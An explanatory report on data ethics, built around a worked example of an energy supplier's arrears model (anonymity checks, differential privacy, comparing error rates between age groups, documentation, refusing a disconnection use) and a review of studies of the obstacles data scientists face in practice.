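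| Birth year, sex, postcode area | To check identity and run the account | Keep apart from the model, for testing |

A half-hourly meter produces 17,520 readings a year, which can reveal when a household gets up and when it goes on holiday. To learn what the model loses without these readings, the data scientist trains it on a sample of 2,000 customers, once with half-hourly readings and once with monthly totals. The assessment has to cover this experiment too, because it uses the readings that the team hopes to avoid. The model finds 76 per cent of the customers who fall behind on their bills with half-hourly readings, and 75 per cent with monthly totals. The supplier chooses monthly totals and deletes the sample.

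The data scientist asks the data owner, the named manager accountable for a data set's quality and for who has access to it, whether the model can use the support register. Customers joined the register so that someone would look after them in a power cut, and many of them told the supplier about an illness. The owner refuses, but she agrees that the support team, who can already see the register, should check it before phoning anyone. This is closer to what the customers expected. Another owner might have decided differently, and she could not have found the answer in any of the forms.

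It is harder to decide whether to keep birth year and sex. The model does not need them, so data minimisation is a reason to drop them, but without them nobody can check whether the model makes more mistakes about older people or about women. *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, in which DrivenData describes its tool Deon, includes both concerns in its first section. One question is whether the team has considered ways to limit its exposure to personal information, and the next is whether it has considered ways to test for biased outcomes, for instance by collecting data on race or gender. The supplier compromises by keeping birth year and sex in a separate table, which the data scientist opens only to test for bias.

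Deon is a program that adds a checklist of 21 questions to the project folder, with sections on data collection, storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. DrivenData recommends adding the checklist as the first step of a project. The storage questions cover security, requests from people who want their data removed, and a plan for deletion. To address them, the supplier keeps the working table on one server, logs who opens it, gives only the support team the key that links codes to names, and sets a deletion date. The checklist is kept in the same folder as the code so that a colleague reviewing the code can also read the checklist.

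### Checking whether someone could recognise a customer

The supplier wants a debt charity to study how well its offers of help work, and prepares an extract without names or codes. It still contains postcode area, birth year, sex and whether the person fell into arrears. The usual first check is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous for a chosen set of columns if every combination of values that occurs in those columns is shared by at least k records. To find k, the data scientist groups the customers by postcode area, birth year and sex, counts each group and takes the smallest count.

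With 12 postcode areas, 70 birth years and two sexes there are 1,680 possible combinations, or about 30 customers in each on average. The average is misleading, because customers are not spread evenly:

| Postcode area | Birth year | Sex | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1984 | Female | 61 |
| City | 1951 | Male | 22 |
| Coast | 1938 | Female | 3 |
| Coast | 1931 | Male | 1 |

The smallest group has one member, so k is 1. Anyone who knows a man of that age on the coast, and knows which company supplies him, can find his row and learn whether he paid his bills.

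The data scientist replaces birth years with ten-year bands, which leaves 168 combinations and raises the smallest group to four people. Merging the two oldest bands raises it to 14. The charity can no longer compare people in their eighties with people in their nineties, but it accepts that loss. The right minimum group size, k, depends on who will receive the table and what they could match it with. In this case the data protection officer had asked for at least ten in the impact assessment, and the company could not have released the extract with a smaller k.

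A k of 14 does not fully protect the man. If all 14 people in his group were in arrears, an acquaintance would learn that he was in debt without knowing which row was his. The check also covers only the columns the data scientist chose. Adding the method of payment could split the 14 into groups of nine, four and one, and the man would be exposed again if he were alone in the last group. To choose the columns, the data scientist has to guess what an outsider already knows, and a neighbour, an employer and a former husband know different things.

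### Publishing counts

The supplier also wants to publish the number of customers in arrears in each town and village every month, so that councils can plan debt advice. These counts can reveal who is in arrears even though they contain no individual records. If a village has three customers in arrears in May and four in June, and only one household moved in, the neighbours may conclude that the new household is in arrears.

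One remedy is differential privacy, which here means adding random noise to each count before publishing it. The probability of publishing any given result with a person in the data is then at most e^ε times the probability without them, and vice versa. The supplier chooses the number ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives more privacy. Adding or removing one customer changes a count by at most 1, so it is enough to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero.

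With ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8 (√2 times the scale). It is larger than 5 in either direction about 8 per cent of the time. No single customer can change the probability of any result by a factor of more than e^0.5, or about 1.65. Each customer lives in only one place, so the same limit holds for the whole table.

An error of three makes little difference to the count for a town with 1,200 customers in arrears. For the village with four, the published figure could easily be 1 or 7, which protects the household but is of little use to a council that wants to know about that village.

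Monthly publication weakens the privacy protection. If the true count stays at four for a year, anyone can average the twelve noisy figures, and the standard deviation of the average is only 0.8. The values of ε add up, so twelve releases at 0.5 come to 6, and e^6 is about 400, which is a very weak guarantee. To stay within 0.5 for the whole year, the supplier would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 34 to every monthly count. The data scientist shows these figures to the director, who decides to publish only once a year, and only for towns. The director has to judge how much accuracy the councils need and how much exposure the customers should bear, because the calculations can't settle either question.

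### Comparing errors between groups

The data scientist tests the model on a past period, for which the supplier knows who fell into arrears, and compares 40,000 customers under 65 (group A) with 10,000 aged 65 and over (group B). In both groups, 4 per cent fell into arrears and the model flagged 75 per cent of them. But it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other customers in group A and 10 per cent in group B.

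| | Group A (under 65) | Group B (65 and over) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Fell into arrears | 1,600 | 400 |
| Found by the model | 1,200 | 300 |
| Missed | 400 | 100 |
| Did not fall into arrears | 38,400 | 9,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,920 | 960 |
| Flagged in total | 3,120 | 1,260 |
| Precision | 38% | 24% |

Precision is the share of flagged customers who fall behind. It is 1,200 out of 3,120 in group A and 300 out of 1,260 in group B. Most flags are wrong even in group A, because far more customers pay than fall behind, so flagging a small percentage of those who pay produces more wrong flags than correct ones. In group B, about three in four flags are wrong.

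The UK government's framework describes two common measures of fairness. Demographic parity means that the same proportion of people in every group get a given outcome. The model fails this test because it flags 7.8 per cent of group A and 12.6 per cent of group B. Equalised odds means that the share of true cases found and the share of false alarms are both the same in every group. The model finds 75 per cent of true cases in both groups, but its share of false alarms differs, so it fails this test too. A team that reported only the share of true cases found could tell the director that the model is fair.

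The government suggests that equal error rates may matter most when a system flags things, such as fraudulent claims, and that proportional access may matter most when a system gives people a service or benefit. The supplier's model does both, so which measure matters more depends on the project brief. If a flag leads to an offer of help, older customers get more offers than younger ones and miss out on help no more often, although 960 of them get a call they don't need. If a flag led to a disconnection warning, an older customer who paid every bill would be twice as likely to receive one as a younger customer who did the same.

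Before choosing a remedy, the data scientist looks for the cause. Many older customers pay by cheque when the paper bill arrives, so their money arrives a few days late and the model counts each payment as missed. Payment method has become a proxy, a piece of data strongly linked to another characteristic, in this case age. The government points out that using proxies is often lawful, and even useful for monitoring, but tells teams to look for any that introduce bias.

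There are several things the supplier could do:

- It could count a payment as missed only after 14 days. Suppose that false alarms in group B then fall to 6 per cent, or 576 people, while the model still finds 300 of the 400. Precision rises to 34 per cent.
- It could require a higher score before flagging anyone over 64. False alarms might fall to 5 per cent, but the model might then find only 240 of the 400 and miss 60 more people who need help. Staff would also be applying a different rule according to age, which calls for legal advice.
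- It could flag younger customers more readily until their false alarms also reached 10 per cent. The rates would match, but 1,920 more people would get a needless call.
- It could leave the model alone and have someone look at each account before phoning.

The director takes the first option and adds the last. The impact assessment had required that no group's false alarm rate be more than one and a half times another's. The original model broke this limit, but the corrected one, with rates of 6 and 5 per cent, meets it. Setting the limit beforehand matters because a team under pressure, with several measures to choose from, can usually find one that its model passes.

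Sometimes no remedy satisfies every measure. Suppose that 8 per cent of group B fell into arrears instead of 4, and that in both groups the model found 75 per cent of the customers who fell into arrears and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of those who did not. In group B, the older customers, it would correctly flag 600 people and wrongly flag 460, so its precision would be 57 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in group A. When groups differ in how often the event happens, a model that raises any false alarms cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision. Someone has to decide which inequality matters less, and to do that they need to know what happens to customers who are flagged.

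The data scientist cannot compare error rates by ethnic group because the supplier does not record ethnicity, and postcodes would give only a rough guess. Rates for small groups are also unreliable. If eight of the 200 customers in a postcode area were in arrears, finding five of them instead of six would lower the detection rate from 75 to 63 per cent. The data scientist reports both problems to the director along with the test results.

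### Documenting the data and the model

The American Statistical Association expects data scientists to take responsibility for assuring that the models they build work and are ethically designed. Much of that responsibility involves keeping records that others can check. The UK government recommends two familiar formats for these records.

A datasheet describes a data set: who collected it and why, what it contains, how the team cleaned it, what is missing and which uses are unsuitable. The supplier's datasheet would record that 4,100 customers joined less than a year ago and have short payment histories, and that late cheques used to look like missed payments. A model card describes a model: its purpose, how its makers tested it, how well it works for different groups and where it fails. The supplier's model card has the table of errors for both age groups, the corrected figures, a note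 that performance by ethnicity was not tested, and the ban on using scores for disconnection.

The impact assessment explains, before the work starts, why the company thinks it acceptable, while the datasheet and the card describe what exists to someone new to the project. The government also tells public bodies to keep a log of important decisions, recording who made each one and on what evidence. A useful entry in the supplier's log might read: "Dropped half-hourly readings; share found fell from 76 to 75 per cent; agreed by the director, 14 March." Anyone who wanted to restore the readings two years later would then have to justify doing so for a gain of one percentage point.

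Government departments must also publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions, in a common format called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Private suppliers have no such obligation, but the ICO considers it good practice for any organisation to publish its impact assessment, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

Banning a use in a model card does not physically prevent it, so the supplier has the scores sent only to the support team's system. The collections team would have to ask for them.

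### Launch and monitoring

The support team starts with 500 flagged customers. A member of staff looks at each account, checks the support register and decides whether to write to the customer. The law would not necessarily have required this. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, British rules generally banned wholly automated decisions with significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions, until 5 February 2026, when more permissive rules based on safeguards took effect. A supplier's own limits on what a score can trigger therefore matter more.

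Every month the data scientist recalculates the error rates for each group, counts how many people accepted help and reads the complaints. Totals can hide a problem that affects one group. The UK government gives the example of a chatbot with 95 per cent positive feedback, where the other 5 per cent may share a protected characteristic such as a disability. The supplier receives few complaints, but if most came from customers with poor hearing, the telephone would be the problem.

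Helping customers also makes the predictions harder to check, because a customer who gets a repayment plan and stays out of arrears looks like a false alarm in next year's data. The support team cannot reach every flagged customer in the first month, so the supplier randomly chooses who gets help first and compares the early group with the late one. This avoids leaving a random group without help that the company thinks they need, and nobody waits longer than they would have because of staffing.

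The data scientist also watches for changes outside the company. In June 2026, StepChange noted that the energy price cap was due to rise by 13 per cent within days. A model trained on earlier bills could easily miss households that had never paid late before such a rise.

One question in Deon's deployment section is whether the team can turn the model off or return to an earlier version. The supplier keeps its simple rule about failed payments ready as a replacement, and the support manager can switch to it without asking anyone if a group's false alarms pass the limit. Another question is what the organisation will do if the results harm users, so the supplier writes a procedure that lets customers find out why it contacted them and have wrong records corrected.

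### Raising a concern

Eight months after the launch, bad debts have risen, and the head of collections asks for the list to decide who should get disconnection warnings. The request is an ordinary one from a senior colleague, and sending the file would take a minute.

The data scientist replies in writing that the project brief rules out this use, and adds that even after the correction, 576 of the 876 older customers on the list, about two in three, would have paid without any warning. The data scientist also offers the head of collections an alternative, a list of customers who already owe money and have not answered three offers of a plan. That list would contain only facts about what customers had done, not predictions.

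If the head of collections insists, the data scientist goes to the director who signed the brief and tells the data protection officer. The officer has a formal reason to act because monitoring the impact assessment is part of the job. Under the ICO's guidance, a substantial change of purpose may mean repeating the assessment. This time the supplier would have to describe disconnection as the purpose, consult customers about it, and consult the ICO before going ahead if a high risk remained. That would at least delay the plan, and the people who would have to defend it would see the numbers.

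The director could still approve it over the officer's written objection. The data scientist could then ask for the disagreement to go in the log, decline to do the work, or take the matter outside the company, which carries risks. The UK government tells public bodies to give people ways to raise concerns and to arrange independent reviews where appropriate. Neither its framework nor Deon gives the data scientist a veto. DrivenData says that it is not up to data scientists alone to decide what is ethical, and that these conversations should be part of a larger commitment by the organisation.

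### What the tools leave to the user

The supplier could have used several ready-made instruments, which differ most in what happens to the answers.

| Tool | Intended users | What the team does | What follows from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Ethics Canvas | Anyone who collects, shares or uses data | Discusses open questions on a worksheet | Up to the team |
| Deon | Data scientists | Answers 21 questions in a file beside the code | Up to the team |
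| Data and AI Ethics Framework | The UK public sector | Works through seven principles and fills in a self-assessment | Up to the organisation's own governance |
| UK Statistics Authority self-assessment | Researchers and statisticians | Scores 22 items and justifies each score | Confirmation, discussion or independent review |

The government's framework is the broadest. According to Data in government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), it first appeared in 2016, and the December 2025 revision drew on feedback from more than 100 users. The revision extended it to AI, added privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability to the existing principles of fairness, accountability and transparency, and introduced the self-assessment tool. Another version was planned for the first half of 2026. The framework does not rank its principles. Where they conflict, as privacy and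 fairness did over birth years, it advises teams to consult the people affected, weigh necessity and proportionality, and monitor the outcome.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Guidelines on using the ethics self-assessment process* sets out a more formal scoring system. Researchers score each item, such as potential harm, indirect identification, consent or public views, from 1 to 3. They also mark whether the project links data sets, uses special categories of personal data or patient records, or concerns protected characteristics or people at greater risk of disadvantage. Any of these changes the overall result. They would mark the supplier's project at least for linking data and for concerning people at greater risk of disadvantage.

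An average can hide a serious problem. If a project scored 1 on 21 items and 3 on potential harm, its unweighted average would be 1.09, close to the best possible. The authority therefore sets a tolerance for each item, usually 3, and the form turns red when a score reaches it, whatever the average. The tolerance for public good is 2, so a project whose benefit still "requires further exploration" gets a warning. Researchers still choose the scores. The supplier's data scientist might give potential harm a 1 if they thought of the friendly phone call, or a 3 if they thought of the collections team having the list.

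Ethics can also be built into the project method, which would fill the gap that CRISP-DM leaves in its middle phases. Such proposals give teams questions to ask as they work, such as who will answer for any harm, whether joining data sets threatens anonymity, and how readers might misinterpret the results. The Ministry of Justice's *Introduction to the MOJ AI and Data Science Ethics Framework* (2025), which the Alan Turing Institute produced with the ministry's staff, takes this approach. The design phase has a "litmus test", a worksheet on stakeholders and a workshop to identify the principles at stake, and the development phase has a second workshop to reflect on those principles. Tying the exercises to phases makes it harder for a team to treat ethics as finished after the first week, though the data scientist still has to notice problems in the data, such as late cheques that look like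 missed payments.

Deon acknowledges that it is too general to recommend specific actions, such as removing a particular variable, and it encourages teams to delete questions that do not apply or mark them as not applicable. It adds a question only if there is a published case in which neglecting it led to real harm. This keeps the checklist short and credible, but it also means the checklist cannot cover a new kind of harm until somebody has been hurt.

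One question is whether the team has taken steps to prevent unintended uses of the model. The supplier could answer yes because it had ruled out disconnection. A supplier that had wanted disconnection from the start could also answer yes, because disconnection would be its intended use.

Of the four processes, only the Statistics Authority's routinely has people outside the project read the answers. Researchers send every completed form to its data ethics team, and even a low-risk project should wait for confirmation. If the team cannot reduce a high risk, the project should go to an independent committee before it proceeds. This process doesn't cover an energy supplier's billing model, so the company would have to find its own outside reader, perhaps the debt charity that already studies its results.

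## What do data scientists say they do, and what gets in the way?

The invented energy supplier gave its data scientist a signed brief, time to test the model for bias and a data protection officer to consult. Real data scientists seldom describe having all of these. In interviews and surveys, most recognise that their work raises ethical and privacy problems, and some have redesigned a system or turned work down because of one. But many say they had no time to fix a problem or could not tell whose job it was, and that their managers cared more about delivery.

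### Who took part

Three recent interview studies come closest to the subject. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU for about an hour each between April and December 2025. They asked how teams keep the data in machine learning systems good enough to meet both engineering and legal requirements. Seven participants were data scientists or managed them, and four were legal or compliance staff.

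Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), both at the University of Bath, interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems for combating human trafficking, including developers, researchers, police officers and charity staff, for *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. Weaver (2026) interviewed nine data scientists from six countries, all of whom also teach the subject, for *Beyond technical fixes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow.

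In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the usual name for work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI systems. In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries in August and September 2024.

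Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers describing their own conduct. People who agree to talk for an hour about compliance probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so practice elsewhere may be worse than they suggest. They also have a motive to blame the organisation instead of themselves. To get franker answers, Wang and Groth described invented situations, such as a promising data set of unknown origin, and asked what the interviewee's team would realistically do. The researchers could not check these predictions against anyone's work. Of the 161 studies in the review, only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work.

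The samples also lean towards large organisations and Western countries. Twelve of Wang and Groth's 14 interviewees worked in organisations with at least 1,000 staff. Only nine of the reviewed studies had participants from Asia. Weaver drew her interviewees from her own professional network. They came from a teaching programme run by the organisation she worked for when she began the study.

Ordinary analytics gets the least attention from researchers. Deng and colleagues left out studies of general software work and of developers employed only in the public sector. Survey researchers often cannot pick out data scientists. Baldwin and colleagues selected people by industry because their paid survey platform did not let them select by role. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), researchers searched for people with skills such as coding and then asked whether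 they worked on AI. A finding about "AI practitioners" may therefore not describe a hospital analyst who forecasts missed appointments. Weaver's nine participants are closer to that analyst, as is the one person in Wang and Groth's sample who builds dashboards for a personnel department.

### What they report doing

Some interviewees have built privacy into a system's design. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees works for an organisation that runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. The developers assumed that an abuser might be watching the screen, so the chatbot has no user accounts, does not collect IP addresses (which can identify a device), resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee helped develop a screening tool for workers. Frontline staff wanted it to store photographs so they could tell apart workers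 with similar names, but the team decided that the photographs could do too much harm. A third, who handles records of assistance to victims, does not share them with the police and gives researchers synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones.

Others have refused to do something. One of Weaver's data scientists worked on brain images for a client who was sure that two regions were linked. The data showed no link, and the client asked for the analysis to be run again and again until the result was statistically significant. The data scientist said no. (Enough attempts will usually produce a "significant" result by chance.)

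The more routine work is checks and paperwork. The data teams in Wang and Groth's study validate their data, monitor it for changes over time and test for bias, though usually with improvised scripts. One data scientist at a bank spends weeks each year writing a 200-page compliance report that explains the team's technical work in plain language.

What people do also depends on their role. Baldwin and colleagues found that product managers tend to set ethical guidelines and arrange training, while developers check a model's outputs and look for more representative data. Testers look for problems that affect vulnerable users. Security and privacy staff focus on encryption and access control, and know less than most others about ethical principles beyond data protection.

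*Advancing Data Equity* (2025) surveyed people who prepare text and speech data for language software. About 77 per cent had collected or labelled data to train models, but only 23 per cent had experience of reducing bias in them. The percentages fit a sample of 47, so the 23 per cent would be 11 people.

Practice seems to have improved. In the pre-2022 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many teams had never tested a model for fairness, and some developers discovered biases by accident. Since 2023, more interviewees have described regular tests, specialist roles and standard documents. They are different people from the earlier interviewees and work at different companies, so the change may partly reflect whom researchers chose to interview. One reviewed study avoids this problem because its author interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported that people around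 them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

### Privacy read as legal compliance

Privacy ranked first in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' ethical concerns, and Deng and colleagues attribute this to privacy regulation. Most of Wang and Groth's interviewees likewise said that audits, legal obligations and the fear of fines drove their work on data quality. In *Privacy in ERP Systems* (2026), a study of people who build and install software for companies' accounts, stock and staff records, one interviewee had never bothered about privacy before the GDPR, while another would put the GDPR at the bottom of the list of priorities.

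People whose concern for privacy comes from the law may do only what they think the law requires. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who searches the dark web and other sources for evidence of trafficking, said, "I only care about GDPR as I protect the data that I have," and added that people who exploit others have no right to privacy. This is a commitment to security rather than privacy, because the investigator protects the data but does not ask whether it was right to collect so much about the people in it, many of whom may have exploited nobody. Another interviewee, who builds tools for police and border work, accepted limits on identifying individuals even if they weakened investigations.

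Teams can also treat compliance as something they finish. A compliance specialist told Wang and Groth that once the legal department had approved a design, teams felt free to do as they liked until the next major review. The energy supplier's head of collections asked for the list eight months after launch, by which time such a team would have stopped checking for compliance problems.

Some data scientists see the difference between a lawful use and a proper one. One of Weaver's interviewees described the need to step back from questions such as whether copyright law technically allows a use and ask, "Are we being the baddies?"

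### Not seeing the problem, or not knowing how to solve it

People can miss an ethical problem because it looks like a technical choice. In 2019 work that Deng and colleagues cite, Passi and Barocas observed that teams often neglected fairness before building a model, when they defined the problem it would solve. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found a similar choice in systems that rate how vulnerable people are. One interviewee noted that if a system prioritizes only women and children, no man can be rated highly vulnerable. The people who define the categories make that decision, even if they don't see it as an ethical one.

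Do-Ngoc and Carmel also asked an investigator who searches visa, travel and financial records for suspicious patterns whether using demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. The investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry." They think the investigator was concerned but couldn't readily put the concern into words, though the investigator could equally have been reluctant to discuss it.

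IT professionals may under-report ethical problems because they fail to recognise them. In a 2023 survey by BCS, the British computing institute, 19 per cent of 1,304 IT professionals said they had met an ethical challenge in deploying a high-stakes system over the past year, according to Tech Monitor. Another 12 per cent were not sure whether they had, according to BCS's *AI brings new ethical challenges and the need for professional registration*. By contrast, all nine of Weaver's data scientists could describe ethical problems from their own work. Weaver had asked them about such problems directly, whereas people who answer a questionnaire may count only scandals.

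Even people who see a problem may not know what to do. One of Weaver's interviewees felt "woefully unprepared". Another had taken a first-year engineering ethics course with three lectures and no credit. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed report a lack of expertise or training, even among people whose job includes responsible AI. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the column for sex, which leaves every proxy for sex in place. In another, many practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then justified the model with the ones they picked. The energy supplier set its limit on false alarms before testing to prevent this kind of after-the-fact justification.

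The knowledge gap extends to basic questions of privacy law. *Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information* (2025) examined what practitioners wrote to each other about the GDPR. These posts have an advantage over interviews because nobody was tailoring their answers to a researcher. Most of the posters held conflicting beliefs about what counts as personal data, and some thought that data identifying only a device were not personal. They also disagreed about whether the law still applies to data once names are replaced with codes. Deng and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lee and colleagues, which found that practitioners lacked combined expertise in privacy and AI.

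Ambiguous rules make this worse. One of Weaver's interviewees did not know whether storing data "sensitively" ruled out copying them to a laptop. This person was happy to follow clear guidelines, but would take "the path of least resistance" when they were ambiguous.

### No time or budget

More than 120 of the reviewed studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. Deng and colleagues describe understaffed teams that have to fit their checks into a schedule set by the people building the product. Some practitioners told researchers that they had tested for bias only superficially and could have done more with extra time. The pressure is heavier in start-ups, where staff recognised that they should test for bias but were busy keeping the company in business.

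Wang and Groth's interviews show that repairing a model that does badly for one group, as the energy supplier's did, can take time because the team may have to collect more data or redesign the inputs. One data scientist told them, "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live." An engineer admitted that the team might try out a data set of doubtful origin to see whether it helped, knowing that this would not meet legal standards.

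Fully deleting someone's data is also expensive. After a company removes a customer from its main table, the customer's details remain in columns calculated from the original data, in old extracts and in the data that trained the model. One interviewee said that retraining the model costs a lot or is not feasible. None of the other interview studies describes this difficulty, perhaps because only Wang and Groth followed data through a whole system.

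Charities face the same problem with less money. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees described organisations that emailed spreadsheets about trafficking survivors without adequate safeguards because they lacked the knowledge and equipment to protect the data. Another interviewee, whose prototype for detecting forced labour at sea remained unfinished, had wanted to spend time with the people it would affect, but the fellowship did not pay for that.

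Lack of time affects other data work as well as ethics. In *The 2026 State of Data Engineering Survey* (Reis, 2026), 59 per cent of 1,101 data professionals named pressure to move fast as a difficulty in data modelling, which means deciding how to structure an organisation's data. The respondents came through Practical Data's own online community and LinkedIn, so the sample was self-selected (Practical Data, 2026). If time pressure hampers even this work, privacy checks that customers won't notice are likely to be neglected.

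### Unclear ownership

In the same survey, 51 per cent of respondents complained of a lack of ownership in data modelling. Departments are also confused about who is responsible for legal duties. "We thought legal was supposed to review these procedures," a data analyst told Wang and Groth, while the lawyers thought the data team was handling them. Both sides wanted the lawyers involved earlier. They usually met when a launch or an audit was close, and by then it was hard to change the data or the design.

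Ownership also becomes unclear in large organisations, where one team collects the data, another transforms them and a third builds the model. A data science manager said that by the time data arrived, "no one really knows who validated what". Another interviewee joked that tracing a data set from its source to the finished model would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. A data scientist may therefore be unable to show why they can legally use the data, even when they can.

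When a company buys parts of its system from other firms, the organisation that wants to test a model for bias may not have the sensitive data it needs. Deng and colleagues describe cases in which another organisation holds that data.

Some people pass the responsibility for ethics to someone else. A developer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethics is up to whoever applies a technology, because its creator cannot know how others will use it. An investigator left the final decision to the courts. A judge can throw out a weak case, but only after the police have acted on the system's output.

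Most of Weaver's interviewees thought that their organisation should look after ethics. One, who examined student projects in a small country, worried about coming across relatives in the data, because companies sometimes handed over customer records with the names still attached. The examiner thought companies should check data before releasing them, but never mentioned raising the matter. Weaver finds this lack of agency surprising in such qualified people, but it may be realistic, because an examiner has no authority over a bank's data releases.

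According to Baldwin and colleagues, Rakova and colleagues had already found by 2021 that misaligned incentives and a lack of accountability kept developers from dealing with ethics early.

### No access to the people affected

The energy supplier invited twenty customers who had been in debt to a meeting and changed its plan in response to what they said. Few practitioners in these studies describe anything similar. In the research that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies have begun to involve users since 2023, but mostly late in development and through intermediaries such as customer service staff. By then, users can report faults but are unlikely to change the system's purpose.

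One obstacle is that experts are expensive and busy. Privacy rules can also get in the way of other ethical work. All the health care studies in the review describe developers who struggled to share data with clinicians because of privacy and compliance restrictions. Limits on collecting demographic data make it harder to find people from marginalised groups, who may have the most to lose.

One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who analyses companies' statements about modern slavery, felt "so far removed from being involved with survivors". A researcher on the screening tool for workers, whose team did talk to real users, said these conversations could quickly change the project's direction.

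This obstacle is well documented for AI products and anti-trafficking work, but neither Wang and Groth nor Weaver reports it as a finding. Weaver's interviewees came closest when they worried that teams of middle-class white men know little about other people's lives. An analyst who builds dashboards for a personnel department may work near the people affected, and may find it easier to reach them than to get them to speak freely to someone who reports on them.

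### Little power to refuse

Some data scientists have refused work without suffering for it. One of Weaver's interviewees left a labelling project that seemed likely to lead to military targeting or discrimination in hiring. The interviewee also recalled a first boss who was willing to drop a client over a junior colleague's doubts, and admitted that being able to refuse without financial worries was partly a privilege. Another of Weaver's data scientists felt that ethical decisions were "a little bit above your pay grade" and relied on the organisation's processes.

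In Wang and Groth's invented case of a data set with no clear origin, several people said they would resist management and block its use until someone had established the legal basis, though this is easier to say in an interview than to do at work. Others admitted that in a fast-moving company the pressure to deliver sometimes outweighs such concerns.

In *Charting the Moral Universe* (2026), a study of data visualisation, people who make charts and graphics for clients described more tactful methods. They advised colleagues to choose which disputes are worth having, and to propose another theme or topic instead of only objecting. One said, "If you offer a problem without a solution, you're not gonna get anywhere." The energy supplier's data scientist also took this approach by offering the head of collections a different list.

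Speaking up about ethical issues is harder for some than for others. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite 2024 work by Widder and colleagues reporting that some members of development teams have more licence to criticise than others. Baldwin and colleagues cite a study of software developers in which a quarter of participants from marginalised groups did not feel able to intervene when an ethical issue arose. A language engineer interviewed for *Advancing Data Equity* thought that the cost of correcting a bias and the damage to the organisation's reputation could discourage people from pointing it out.

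Job security probably matters too. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Work and Salary Survey* (2026) found that, among the association's members in US federal jobs, the share who were very satisfied with their job security fell from 84 per cent in 2020 to 13 per cent. The survey did not cover whether these members have become less willing to object. Among all employed members, 52 per cent were very satisfied with their opportunity to use professional judgement, which is better than the interviews would suggest. But most members who took part work in universities, and only about one in seven of those invited replied.

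### Reward for delivery

Wang and Groth's interviewees described data quality work as invisible. Performance reviews and project schedules rarely accounted for it, and people noticed it when something failed or an auditor asked for evidence. One engineer's team only drew diagrams of where its data came from "when something goes wrong". The European draft framework has the same bias, since its measure of data scientists is the value of their analytics.

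A university researcher interviewed by Weaver described a similar incentive in academic publishing, where authors add a paragraph on ethics at the end of a paper and most reviewers hardly look at it. A specialist in supply chain software told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that "we still need to drive revenue first" and that most companies cared about forced labour only under pressure from investors. An adviser said that a non-profit project's customer is the donor, not the person it is meant to help.

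According to Deng and colleagues, many practitioners have seen colleagues avoid responsible AI work in favor of better-resourced projects. But several recent studies found companies that include good documentation in some employees' performance targets, and those employees kept doing it even though documentation was laborious.

### Which obstacles recur

The table shows how prominent each obstacle is in the three interview studies and the review.

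| Obstacle | Wang and Groth | Do-Ngoc and Carmel | Weaver | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy read as legal compliance | Main finding | Some interviewees | Some interviewees | Some studies |
| Not seeing the problem or knowing how to solve it | Main finding | Main finding | Main finding | More than 120 studies |
| No time or budget | Main finding | Some interviewees | One interviewee | More than 120 studies |
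| Unclear ownership | Main finding | Some interviewees | Main finding | Some studies |
| No access to the people affected | Not reported | Main finding | Not reported | Main finding |
| Little power to refuse | Some interviewees | Some interviewees | Some interviewees | Some studies |
| Reward for delivery | Main finding | Some interviewees | One interviewee | Main finding |

Lack of knowledge and lack of time are the most widely reported obstacles. The figure of more than 120 is a number of studies, not people, and it includes any study in which even a few participants mentioned the obstacle. All the reviewers have published research that met their own criteria, so the review partly summarizes their own work. Still, the same complaints come from bankers in the EU, anti-trafficking developers and a small group of data scientists who mostly have no connection with any of them.

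Evidence about data scientists' power to refuse unethical requests appears throughout the sources, but it is weak because it comes mostly from a few people's recollections, which conflict. Only Weaver's interviewees describe a client asking for a false result, and only two of the nine mentioned any unethical requests from clients. Interviewees may have had good reason not to mention such requests, particularly if they had agreed to them.

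### Can they raise, assess and decide?

The role frameworks expect people to be aware of ethical issues and, as they become more senior, to raise them, assess them and decide what to do.

Most of these practitioners are free to raise a concern, but nobody may act on it. Many respondents to the BCS survey felt that their organisations did not support them when they flagged an ethical problem. The interviewee who builds police and border tools argued for a more humanitarian way of classifying vulnerable people and developed a model for it, but few agencies adopted it. An associate under the British framework who reported a risk "through the right channels" could also see little done about it, and would still have done everything the role requires.

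Data scientists assess a good deal, but mainly whether the model works. Wang and Groth's interviewees could produce accuracy checks and some bias tests, but many doubted that they could assemble the full record that European law requires. They usually wrote documents afterwards, in separate places, and the documents did not agree. One of Weaver's data scientists had received ethics training but had never seen ethics "built into a workflow" at any employer. Under the four tests for an operationalised duty, data scientists often lack the definite step and the record, even where someone is willing to do the work.

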